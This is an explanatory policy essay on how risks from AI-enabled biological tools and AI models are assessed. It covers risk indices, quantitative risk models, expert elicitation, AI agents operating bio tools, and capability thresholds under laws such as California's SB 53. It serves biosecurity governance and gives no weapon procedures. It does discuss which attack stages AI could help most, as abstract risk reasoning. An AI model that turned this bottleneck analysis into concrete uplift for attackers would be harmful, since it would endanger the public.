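RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a UK think tank, ranked real tools in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in September 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method in six steps. The assessors defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and laboratory automation. They then searched the literature, asked experts for suggestions and ran targeted searches, which produced 1,131 tools (Chan and colleagues give 1,107). From these they chose 57 of the most advanced, aiming for a mix of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.

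The assessors then surveyed the field, recording when and where developers had released the 57 tools, and mapped each tool to the stages of a pathway to harm that it might assist. They rated each tool on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, and combined these ratings into a composite score. The scores placed 13 tools in the Red band ("recommended action"), 15 in the Amber band ("consider action") and 29 in a band that needed no immediate action.

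A Red rating reflects both what a tool can do and how easily people can get it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, Red indicates high concern, and the functions behind it include predictions that could help someone make a pandemic pathogen harder to control. Amber tools warrant a case-by-case follow-up assessment. The bands are therefore mainly useful for deciding which tools to examine more closely. A Red rating doesn't mean that anyone has misused the tool or that a laboratory has confirmed the danger.

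The assessors picked the 57 tools because they were advanced, so the share rated Red (13 tools, or 23 per cent) can't be applied to all 1,131 biological AI tools. The selection also doesn't show that the other 1,074 are safe. An older tool that is reliable and easy to use might score highly on maturity and availability, but a filter for the most advanced capabilities could remove it before anyone rates it.

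Outsiders can't check individual ratings because the index doesn't name the 57 tools. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a short hackathon project, Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) interpret this as a deliberate precaution against helping attackers choose tools. They wanted to find out which national rules cover the protein engineering tools, the category with the most Red ratings, but without the names they had to build a substitute list from a public database. Their list missed some influential protein models that the database classed as general-purpose, and at least one other that it omitted. Withholding the names is probably still right for a list sorted by danger, but it makes publishing the scoring method in detail more important.

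### What the National Academies would add

The US National Academies built a ranking framework for synthetic biology in 2018, at the request of the Department of Defense and other agencies. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* says the framework is meant to identify and prioritise areas of concern, including capabilities that don't exist yet. Experts judge each capability on four factors: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what an actor would need, and how far society could mitigate the harm.

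The last factor has no obvious counterpart in the Global Risk Index, and it can change the ranking. If two capabilities are equally dangerous and equally easy to use, but hospitals could detect and treat the effects of only one, an assessor who rates only the tools would score them the same. Under the National Academies' framework, the untreatable one would rank higher. The disadvantage is that assessors need to be able to judge public health and law enforcement as well as software, which is presumably why the 2018 framework was meant for experts in intelligence and public health as well as biologists.

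In their 2025 report on AI in the life sciences, the National Academies assessed how much AI adds to a capability, which they call ∆AI. They designed this assessment for use with the 2018 framework. For example, if the conventional method rates 4 out of 5 for usability and the AI tool also rates 4, ∆AI is zero. A tool that raises the rating from 1 to 3 matters more, although its final score is lower.

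### Reading about tools instead of testing them

The assessors can index 57 tools only because they can rate a tool without running it. In *Why we recommend risk assessments over evaluations for AI-enabled biological tools (BTs)*, Smith, Rose and colleagues make CLTR's case for this approach. They use "risk assessment" to mean a review of the scientific literature combined with expert opinion, and "evaluation" to mean a direct test of the tool.

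They argue that biological tools are too varied for a shared set of tests. A test of whether a tool can design harmful proteins is useless for a tool that assembles genomes, and each tool needs testers with different technical skills. It is also hard to pick a few tools to test. Governments can find the leading chatbots by looking at a handful of companies and the computing power they use, but universities and firms of every size build leading biological tools, some with little computing power. AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations to train, only 3 per cent of the reporting threshold that the US set in 2023 for models trained on biological sequences. Building a test can also be dangerous, because it may mean working out how to do a step that an attacker needs.

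If, to use invented figures, a review takes two person-days and a test takes 30, the six specialists could spend their 120 person-days reviewing 60 tools or testing four. They could also review 45 and test the most worrying one. Smith and colleagues recommend something like this last option, with reviews covering a broad range of tools and testing following only for high-risk groups where the literature and experts can't provide enough information for a decision.

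This is a good argument about where to start, but part of it also counts against reviews. Smith and colleagues say that nobody knows which steps in making a biological weapon are the main bottlenecks, so nobody can tell which tools most need testing. Reviewers need the same knowledge to rate misuse potential. Reviews may improve this understanding, as Smith and colleagues expect, but until they do, the ratings depend on guesses about bottlenecks.

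Published work can also make risk look lower or higher than it is. Developers usually report what a tool does well on its intended task, which is little evidence of whether someone could use it to cause harm, and dangerous uses that take some effort to find may not have been written about. *Virologist Opinions* warns that relying solely on the theoretical potential for misuse may instead overestimate risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that existing studies of AI and biological risk were at an early stage and often speculative, and concluded that the tools available in late 2024 posed no immediate risk.

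That conclusion doesn't necessarily conflict with 13 Red ratings the following year. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* looked for evidence that tools make an attack more likely once every other step is taken into account, whereas the index was meant to find the tools that most need attention. Sorting a list always puts something at the top, even if everything on it is harmless. Bands with fixed cut-offs can avoid this, provided someone can explain what a tool must be able to do to reach Red.

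### How much a ranking depends on its scorers

A simple check is to have two people rate the same tools independently. Suppose they each rate 100 tools, mark 25 as Red and agree on 80. Their agreement is weaker than that total suggests, because only 15 tools are Red on both lists and they would have agreed on about 62 tools by assigning their Red ratings at random. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.47 in this case, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

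Weights can matter just as much. Suppose one tool rates 5 for capability and 2 for availability, and another rates 3 and 5. With equal weights they score 3.5 and 4.0, so the second ranks higher. If capability counts for more than 60 per cent of the score, the first ranks higher. With the same ratings and a Red cut-off of 3.9, only the second tool is Red when capability counts for 50 per cent, and only the first is Red when it counts for 70 per cent.

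Zakaria's presentation of the Global Risk Index gives neither the weights nor a measure of agreement between scorers. Readers need both to judge how different the lowest Red tool is from the highest Amber one. A team could address this by recalculating every score under a wide range of weights and with each scorer left out in turn. Tools that stay Red throughout deserve attention first. An extra day of expert work is likely to be worth more on tools that move in and out of Red than on any others on the list.

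Clear criteria should also improve agreement. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that US agencies use an objective and transparent framework, with defined criteria that both experts and AI systems can apply, to decide whether research falls under new federal restrictions. That working paper deals with proposed research, not AI tools, but the same approach would suit an index. Experts should disagree less about whether a published study has shown that a tool's predictions hold up in a laboratory than about whether the tool could help an attacker. Even so, two reviewers can agree and both be wrong if they read the same paper and it overstates how well the tool works.

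### What thresholds about chatbots can miss

Most company thresholds in biology concern a general model that helps someone with little training, while the Global Risk Index covers a different set of tools. Its 57 finalists come from 24 countries, and eight of the 13 rated Red are fully open source. A separate survey in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. A company's safety framework has no effect on a tool that a university group has put online for anyone to download.

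Some of these tools may also matter most to experts, as Sandbrink expected, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that they could make deadlier attacks possible. A few companies have an upper threshold for help to experts, but they apply it to their own general models. An index can easily overlook experts, as a novice-only threshold does, if it lowers a tool's score for being hard to use. In the earlier table, the rating of 1 for ease of use lowers tool A's average from 3.0 to 2.5, although the difficulty might not stop an expert. Assessors could avoid this by giving each tool one score for novices and another for well-equipped experts.

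Finding a dangerous open tool is easier than deciding what to do about it. Developers can't withdraw software that people have already copied, so restricting access may achieve least for the tools with the highest availability scores. For tools that developers still control, *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) considers *managed access*, in which developers decide who can use a tool and how. Rivera thinks this is probably the wrong response to current tools, because many are built by academic groups that couldn't afford to run such a system, and because nobody can say which tools need it without clear threat models. A high index score doesn't show that a tool needs managed access unless it comes with an account of the threat.

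Rivera also reports an argument from protein designers that a design on a computer is harmless until someone makes it, and that users have to test many designs to find one that works. He accepts this but expects it to become less true as designs improve. A user has to make and test about 1,000 designs if one in 1,000 works, but only about ten if one in ten does. A maturity rating should record this success rate, because a better tool could let a much smaller laboratory do the work even if the tool is no easier to use.

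### When an agent operates the tool

The skill scale assumes that a person will operate the tool, but AI agents make that assumption doubtful. According to Axios, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company said it had not made such research abilities generally available in its most capable model.

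In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models for RAND. They first asked the models which tool suited a given function, such as designing a protein. Many scored about 80 per cent, whether they chose from a list or answered in their own words. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic biological task and the model had to work out which function it required. Some of the closed models refused many of these questions, or a filter blocked them, but models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse.

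The researchers then gave agents two real tools, one for prediction and one for protein design, and asked them to navigate the software, recognise what information they needed and carry out basic operations. The agents could operate both tools, but most couldn't do so consistently, and success depended on the protein involved. Many failures came from mishandling data or from mistakes in working autonomously. Giving the agents more biological detail helped only in some cases, so an expert couldn't rely on improving the results by supplying it.

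These basic exercises weaken the case for treating a complicated interface as a safeguard, though they don't show that a novice with an agent could design anything dangerous. The agents often failed at handling files and data rather than at biology, and developers of general AI agents have strong commercial reasons to fix such errors. A tool's skill rating could therefore become outdated even if the tool doesn't change.

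The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how combining agents and tools could add risk, either by lowering the expertise needed to use existing capabilities or by helping sophisticated actors do things that were previously impractical. The Forum also suggests that agents may reproduce some functions of a restricted tool from published work, in which case the tool's availability rating would be too low. It cites experimental work indicating that safeguards built into individual tools are unlikely to be enough when an agent operates them. The brief is preliminary and draws largely on expert opinion, so most of these points are reasons to investigate rather than measured effects.

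One new agent could change many of an index's scores at once. Suppose ten of the 29 tools in the lowest band are there only because they are hard to use. If a new agent can run such software reliably, all ten could move up. There are too many combinations of tools to score them all, as the number of pairs in the previous section shows. But assessors could rate each of the 57 tools twice, once for a person working alone and once for the same person with the best available agent, for a total of 114 ratings. They could then directly test only the tools whose band differs between the two ratings.

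### Keeping the ranking up to date

Most of the 57 finalists were less than 18 months old when the index team did its research, so the ranking was likely to become outdated quickly. RAND itself describes existing assessments of biological tools as mostly static and descriptive, and it is developing the Risk Index Observatory to replace a one-off list with continuous monitoring. The public will see summaries, while trusted government users will get more detailed assessments.

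RAND eventually wants automated web searches to find new tools in near-real time. A specialised language model would screen the tools by reading their technical descriptions, and experts would review the ones it picked out. This would let a small staff follow a fast-growing field, but a dangerous tool that the model dismissed might never reach an expert. RAND could estimate how often this happened by sending experts a random sample of dismissed tools. The sample would have to be fairly large. If the model dismissed 1,000 tools and experts found nothing worrying in a random 50, there could still be nearly 60 dangerous ones among those dismissed, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

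The observatory will also need rules for when a change calls for action. Participants in a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* recommended measurable indicators with "if–then" thresholds for cases where nobody can fully quantify the risk. For an index, such a rule might require assessors to rate a tool again within a month if an agent completes the tool's standard tasks in nine out of ten attempts.

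RAND also plans a calculator for developers of biological tools. They will enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and receive a risk estimate and suggested voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate, and a developer could enter flattering answers. But an academic group without a safety team could use the calculator before putting a tool online, while it can still withhold part of the tool or limit who gets it.

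## Estimating the risk in numbers

An assessor can tell from a ranking which tool to examine first, but not how much harm that tool might add in a year or whether the amount would be acceptable. For that, assessors need a number. They get one by multiplying three quantities for each pathway:

*expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per successful attempt*

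They add up the results for all the pathways, first for the baseline and then for a world where attackers have the AI system. The difference between the two totals is AI's contribution. Anterola and colleagues apply this formula to both cyberattacks and biological attacks.

Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack, each has a 0.2 per cent chance of success, and a success would kill 5,000 people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, from an attack that succeeds about once in 50 years. Now suppose a model increases the attempts to 15 a year and the chance of success to 0.4 per cent. Expected harm rises to 300 deaths a year, so the model adds 200. The extra attempts alone would have added 50 deaths, and the better chance of success alone would have added 100. The other 50 arise because the extra attempts are also more likely to succeed.

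Anterola and colleagues also multiply the harm by a factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the developer's servers, lower if the developer vets users, and possibly higher if anyone can download the weights. They chose these values themselves and say that a real audit would have to measure them.

### How the steps combine

When every step in a pathway must succeed, assessors multiply the steps' chances of success. When an attacker can complete a step by any of several routes, they multiply the chances that each route fails and subtract the result from one. If one route works 20 per cent of the time and another works 10 per cent of the time, both fail 72 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.9), so the attacker completes the step 28 per cent of the time.

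The table applies both rules to an invented pathway with four unnamed steps.

| Change to the pathway | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Step one rises from 0.5 to 1 | 1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Step three rises from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.008 |
| Step two gains a second route, with a chance of 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.0028 |

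Doubling the chance of success at any step doubles the overall chance, so a bottleneck matters only because it leaves more room for improvement. Attackers already succeed at the first step half the time, so a model that guaranteed success there could at most double the overall chance. They succeed at the third step only one time in ten, so help there could raise the overall chance as much as tenfold. A team that starts from outcomes should therefore set its capability thresholds at the bottlenecks.

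But testing only the bottleneck can miss the combined effect of small gains at several steps. If a model made each of the four steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the total would rise to about 0.0077, almost as high as with the fourfold gain at step three. A tester who examined the steps one at a time might not find any of the four gains alarming.

A team that overlooked the second route at step two would estimate the chance of success at 0.002 when it was 0.0028, or 40 per cent higher. The error could grow as models improve. If a model raised the overlooked route's chance from 0.1 to 0.5, the overall chance of success would reach 0.006, while the team's estimate stayed at 0.002. An exhaustive search for pathways can prevent this error, even if the team never tests most of the pathways it finds.

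Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and treat two of them, acquiring materials and delivering the agent, as having alternative routes. They warn that giving such a stage a single small probability understates the risk. They acknowledge that experts dispute how interchangeable the routes are.

The rule for alternative routes assumes that they fail independently. If both routes at step two fail for the same reason, such as the attacker's lack of skill, the second may add nothing, so the rule can overstate the chance of success. Multiplying the steps can understate it. Suppose one person in ten can do step A and one in ten can do step B. Multiplying gives a 1 per cent chance of doing both, but if the same people can do both, the right answer is 10 per cent. Assessors avoid this second error by asking for the chance of success at each step among people who have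 completed all the earlier ones.

### Getting the inputs from experts

Someone still has to supply the probabilities. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps for doing this, which they developed for cyberattacks and expect to work for biological weapons too:

1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method.
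2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps they must complete and the damage a success would do.
3. Estimate all of these for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose *key risk indicators*, which are measurements of a model, such as benchmark scores, that provide evidence about the estimates.
5. Ask experts how the estimates would change for models with different scores.
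6. Combine the answers into a range for the total risk.

Choosing scenarios already involves some guesswork. In cybersecurity, Murray and colleagues' categories produced 560 combinations, of which the researchers kept only a small selection, favouring attacks that were plausible and had happened before. They admit that this biases the method against new kinds of attack, which they consider acceptable for a forecast of the next 12 months. The bias would be harder to accept in biology, where the main worry is an attack that has never happened.

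The fifth step relies on *expert elicitation*, a structured way of getting probabilities from specialists. Murray and colleagues name a benchmark task and ask each expert to imagine a model that can do everything up to that difficulty but usually fails at anything harder. The expert then estimates how likely an attacker with this model would be to complete a given step of the attack, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts discuss their answers as a group and can revise them before the organisers combine them.

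Experts repeat this for about five levels of capability and for most of the inputs, so one scenario can take up to a month of part-time work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method, nine cybersecurity experts did the exercise for one scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers experimented with using language models to simulate experts. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts closely matched one of two human groups in their trends and reasoning. This is encouraging, but it doesn't settle what to do when the simulated experts differ from the other group.

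In the final step, a computer draws one value for each input from an expert's range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. This technique, *Monte Carlo simulation*, produces a range of possible totals instead of a single figure. Murray and colleagues use only one expert's answers in each run. If they mixed experts' answers within a run, one expert's high estimates would often cancel out another's low ones, and the final range would not show how much the two disagreed.

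Several of the method's simplifications probably make its estimates too low. Murray and colleagues make no allowance for routes they haven't thought of. They also leave out the possibility that a better chance of success attracts more attackers, although they expect that it might. They say the method probably underestimates risk when a few extreme events cause most of the harm, and recommend modelling such events separately. Pandemics fit this pattern well, so anyone who used the method for biology would need to correct this underestimate first.

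The indicators can also become outdated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, names Cybench and BountyBench as the main benchmarks in the December 2025 cyber work. By July 2026 Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because it was saturated, with leading models scoring about 93 per cent.

### GovAI's estimate for lone attackers

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for GovAI, is the most detailed public attempt to quantify the risk of biological misuse. It covers a single pathway, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. It excludes state programmes, larger groups and agents that don't spread from person to person.

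Righetti multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given education and enough money
- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
- the share of those who could also manage the practical side of an attack
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it did

He estimates the first four separately for about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science and technical subjects, and 200 million others. His evidence includes past cases, comparable events in other fields, interviews, and a survey of 46 experts and 22 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records.

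He then supposes that AI passes two tests, by enabling an extra 10 per cent of the science graduates to make a known virus in a randomised trial and by helping to produce attack plans that a panel of judges finds satisfactory. (The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, described earlier, found no sign of a rise that large, though its participants and tasks were different.) Righetti estimates that, with no new safeguards, AI at this level would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to about 1 per cent and add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If AI or other tools also helped to identify a more dangerous virus, his estimate of expected deaths would rise from 14,000 to about 52,000 a year.

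Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft, spent about five hours each on their own estimates, and could change them after seeing a summary of the others' answers. The table gives the central estimates before any new safeguards, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Who estimated | Yearly chance of an epidemic, baseline | Yearly chance with AI | Expected deaths a year, baseline | Expected deaths with AI |
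|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

Righetti concludes that the reviewers' medians were similar to his own, which is fair for each column, given the width of the ranges. But a developer mainly needs to know how much risk AI adds, and the estimates differ more on that. With AI, the experts' central estimate rises by 2,000 deaths a year, a sixth of the increase in Righetti's. Part of the gap comes from their estimates of how many people could carry out such an attack. With AI, Righetti's rose from 89,000 to 981,000, and the experts' rose from 75,000 to 350,000. The experts' medians also look inconsistent with each other,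 because their chance of an epidemic tripled while their expected deaths rose by only 40 per cent. This can happen when medians are taken separately for each question, even if each person's own answers are consistent.

The superforecasters thought more people might try than Righetti did. The top of their range for science graduates was one in a million each year, about three times his. They also put fewer people in the least educated group than he did. The experts were more doubtful than Righetti that members of that group could manage the practical side, putting their chance at 5.5 to 40 per cent, compared with his 10 to 70. Both the superforecasters and the experts thought the chance of a release becoming an epidemic depended on the attacker's training, whereas Righetti had used one figure for everybody. Estimates varied much more within each group than between the groups, and some individuals'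 90 per cent ranges didn't overlap.

The reviewers' estimates are a weaker check than 11 independent estimates would be, because the reviewers read Righetti's reasoning and numbers first. This probably pulled their answers towards his. He says he chose to give them more information even though this would anchor them.

The headline figures are medians, and in a distribution with a long upper tail the average is much higher than the median. If Righetti's results roughly follow a log-normal curve, which is common when many uncertain quantities are multiplied together, the average is about four times the median both with and without AI. The expected harm in his model is an average, so 12,000 extra deaths a year probably understates it.

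Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that more people would attempt attacks once they become easier. He doubles the share of science graduates who would try, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. No benchmark can measure whether better tools would tempt more people to try. In his estimate, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only this group's laboratory success rate rises, to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if only the share who try rises, to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

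### A minimum threshold for cyberattacks but not for biology

Besides an estimate, Anterola and colleagues wanted a floor, a minimum threshold that every company would share and outsiders could check. They could propose one for cyberattacks, at least as an illustration. The UK's AI Security Institute has a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. A model would reach the floor if it completed the whole attack at least once, using a fixed amount of computing. No model had done so before 2026. In tests that spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six.

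The proposed rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to keep one lucky run from deciding the result. But with the type of interval the rule uses, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one success in ten would trigger the floor. Requiring a minimum number of successes would easily fix this, and anyone can find the problem because the rule is precise.

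Anterola and colleagues justify the floor mainly by the change from no complete attacks to some. They also estimated the harm in dollars, but the floor doesn't depend on that estimate, which scales with a figure for worldwide cybercrime that could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year.

The same method did not produce a floor for biology. Of the seven possible indicators assessed, none met all three criteria: covering the whole pathway, leaving room for scores to rise, and being accepted by researchers outside the company that used it. The measured help from AI was largest at the planning stage, where models had already reached the top of some tests, but it was small and uncertain for the pathway as a whole. As with step one in the invented pathway, gains in planning can't raise the total much further while other stages remain difficult.

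They also lacked expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage. Earlier biological exercises had each addressed part of this problem. For example, a RAND study compared attack plans that people made with and without a language model, but scored each plan as a whole. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem for the EU, with SaferAI responsible for the risk modelling.

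The more fundamental difference from cybersecurity is that sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide useful data on any of the three quantities in the formula. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so analysts can compare their estimates with breach reports and correct them. Anterola and colleagues call the biological estimates structured expert opinion, which more elicitation can refine but not test against real attacks.

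They do describe what a biological floor might look like. Experts would estimate how much a model improved the chance of success at the stages that depend on physical resources or practical skill. A simulation would combine their estimates, and the floor would apply if the improvement at the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a set level, such as twofold. Using the 90th percentile makes the rule cautious, because a model that probably improves the chance of success by only 1.2 times would still trigger it if the experts gave a 10 per cent chance to a more than twofold improvement.

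Righetti estimated biological risk in numbers and Anterola and colleagues declined to, but they don't really disagree. Righetti's upper estimate of deaths with AI is about 250 times his lower one. A range that wide can help people argue about priorities, but a company couldn't use it to decide whether a model had crossed a risk threshold.

### From acceptable risk to a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using such estimates to set capability thresholds, a use that doesn't require them to be precise. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then models the pathways to harm and sets the threshold at the level of capability that would push the risk above that limit.

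Suppose the invented pathway is attempted ten times a year, and the company will accept at most one additional successful attack every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. The baseline is 0.02 successes a year (10 × 0.002), so the acceptable total is 0.07 a year, or a 0.007 chance of success per attempt. If AI affects only step three, that step's chance of success can rise from 0.1 to 0.35 before the risk becomes unacceptable. The company should set its capability threshold below the level at which AI would raise the chance to 0.35.

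But if there are 40 attempts a year, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.16 at step three. The capability threshold falls by more than half because of a number that the company can't observe. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. They would also consider expert judgement, safety margins and the benefits of a capability, and would give risk estimates more weight if the estimates became more reliable.

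Even rough estimates may improve on current practice. Koessler and colleagues think that companies have mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to catastrophe and given little attention to how likely that is. Thresholds set this way can be too strict when other barriers would stop an attack. Stating risks in the same units also lets a company compare the risk from biological misuse with the risk from cyberattacks and spend its safety budget where it would prevent the most harm.

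The limit has to cover the same pathways as the estimate. US regulators used to set three separate limits for the main dangers of a rocket launch, each about 30 in a million, and replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. A developer that estimated the risk from lone attackers and compared it with a limit meant for *all* biological misuse would make no allowance for risk from the other pathways. The period also matters, because a 12-month limit suits company planning but could miss a weapon that takes several years to develop.

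Nobody has settled what the limit should be. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people varied between industries and countries from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. Righetti puts the rise in the chance of an epidemic at about one percentage point a year, with a range of 0.1 to 10. Even the bottom of his range, 1 in 1,000, is a thousand times higher than the most lenient limit. The comparison is imperfect, because limits for a tunnel or a factory may not suit a technology used worldwide. Still, it shows that a very uncertain estimate can sometimes be good enough for a decision.

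A company that sets its own limit also has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors to estimate separate parts of the pathway. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to steer the total.

### Checking the numbers without past attacks

Critics can reasonably object that an estimate nobody can check against events is only a guess, and that writing it as a number makes it look more reliable than it is. People are also likely to repeat "12,000 deaths" without the range.

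Murray and colleagues reply that numerical estimates are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a company says that its AI model "significantly" increases risk, almost any later event would be consistent with the claim. But if it predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays the same, something in its risk model must be wrong.

This reply works much better for cybercrime than for epidemics. If Righetti's baseline of 0.15 per cent a year is right, the chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 98.5 per cent. If the true figure is 1 per cent, the chance is still about 90 per cent, so ten years without one would be very weak evidence about which figure is correct. They would be stronger evidence against the top of his range, 13 per cent a year, which gives only about a 25 per cent chance of ten years without one.

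Assessors can check some of the inputs much sooner, without waiting for an attack. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, both groups succeeded far less often than the researchers had planned for. This result exposed a large error in a guess about one part of the pathway. Murray and colleagues want to do this deliberately in cybersecurity, by publishing predictions of uplift studies' results before the studies begin. Biologists could do the same. Experts who predicted several trials well would deserve more trust on questions that can't be tested in trials.

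Numbers also make it easier to see where people disagree. Two experts arguing about whether a model is "dangerous" may not realise that they agree about its abilities and disagree about how many people would try to misuse it. Righetti's inputs also show where more evidence would help. He considers the evidence strongest on how many people have the relevant education and how deadly epidemics are, and weakest on how many people would attempt an attack and whether the virus they made would spread.

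A developer can't answer either of the last two questions by testing its own model. Governments may have intelligence about people who have considered such attacks, while companies know more about what their models can do and how people use them. Koessler and colleagues give this division of knowledge as one reason risk estimates are so unreliable. A company that estimates the risk alone has to guess the number of attempts and multiply every other figure in the calculation by that guess.

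## What laws and official guidance require

The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union specify things such as how bad an outcome must be to count, which risks a developer must look for, or how much computing power brings a model under the rules. None of them sets a maximum acceptable probability of a biological attack. The US state laws define an unacceptable outcome, which pushes developers towards threshold-based assessment. The EU also names a few risks but requires developers to search for others. US policy on laboratory research requires institutions to check every biology project, though only against a short list of outcomes.

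### The Seoul commitments

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), agreeing to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. More companies had signed by February 2025. Each framework was to set the threshold at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. According to a UK government press release, the companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the most extreme cases, if safeguards couldn't keep the risk below the threshold.

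This is broadly threshold-based assessment, but the companies choose both the outcome and the threshold. They take advice from their home governments "as appropriate", and no regulator checks the result. As the summit ended, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Two years later, the companies' thresholds still differed on who gets the help, what that help is compared with and how severe the harm must be.

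### California, New York and Illinois

California was the first US state to require such frameworks. Its law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

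The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish and follow a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and decide whether to release a model. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must also send the state a summary of any assessments of risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months.

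The law doesn't specify where to set a threshold, which tests to run or how strong the evidence must be. On a literal reading, a company has to describe its approach to using outside assessors but doesn't have to use them much. The law does make it harder to change a threshold quietly, because a company that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

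#### What a cut-off of 50 people includes

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For biology, the incident must involve the model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon.

Lawmakers in California and New York started with a higher cut-off. An earlier version of California's SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York's original law used 100 or more, and an amendment changed this to more than 50, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

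A team might catalogue 100 pathways and estimate how many people a successful attack would kill or seriously injure. Even an estimate of 100 people would be far below the severity that some company thresholds require.

| People killed or seriously injured | Pathways in this range | Pathways at or above this range |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 million | 5 | 5 |
| 1,001 to 1 million | 15 | 20 |
| 51 to 1,000 | 30 | 50 |
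| 50 or fewer | 50 | 100 |

The statutory cut-off includes 50 of these pathways. A cut-off of 1,000 would include 20, and a cut-off of a million would include five. A company that assessed only those five pandemic-scale pathways would cover a tenth of the pathways that could meet the law's definition. The other 45 would include many toxins and non-contagious agents, which Pannu and colleagues would test later.

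Counting serious injuries lowers the cut-off further. An attack that killed 14 people, as Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway did, would qualify if it also seriously injured at least 37 others. An attack on crops or livestock could qualify without hurting anyone if it destroyed more than $1 billion of property.

One test of troubleshooting may cover many pathways, so a developer doesn't necessarily need 50 separate tests. But the developer has to base its threshold on the least severe outcome the law covers. If a model can help someone poison 60 people long before it can help anyone start a pandemic, a pandemic threshold will be too high for the law's purposes. OpenAI's High level, which has no minimum number of victims, fits the statute better than Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

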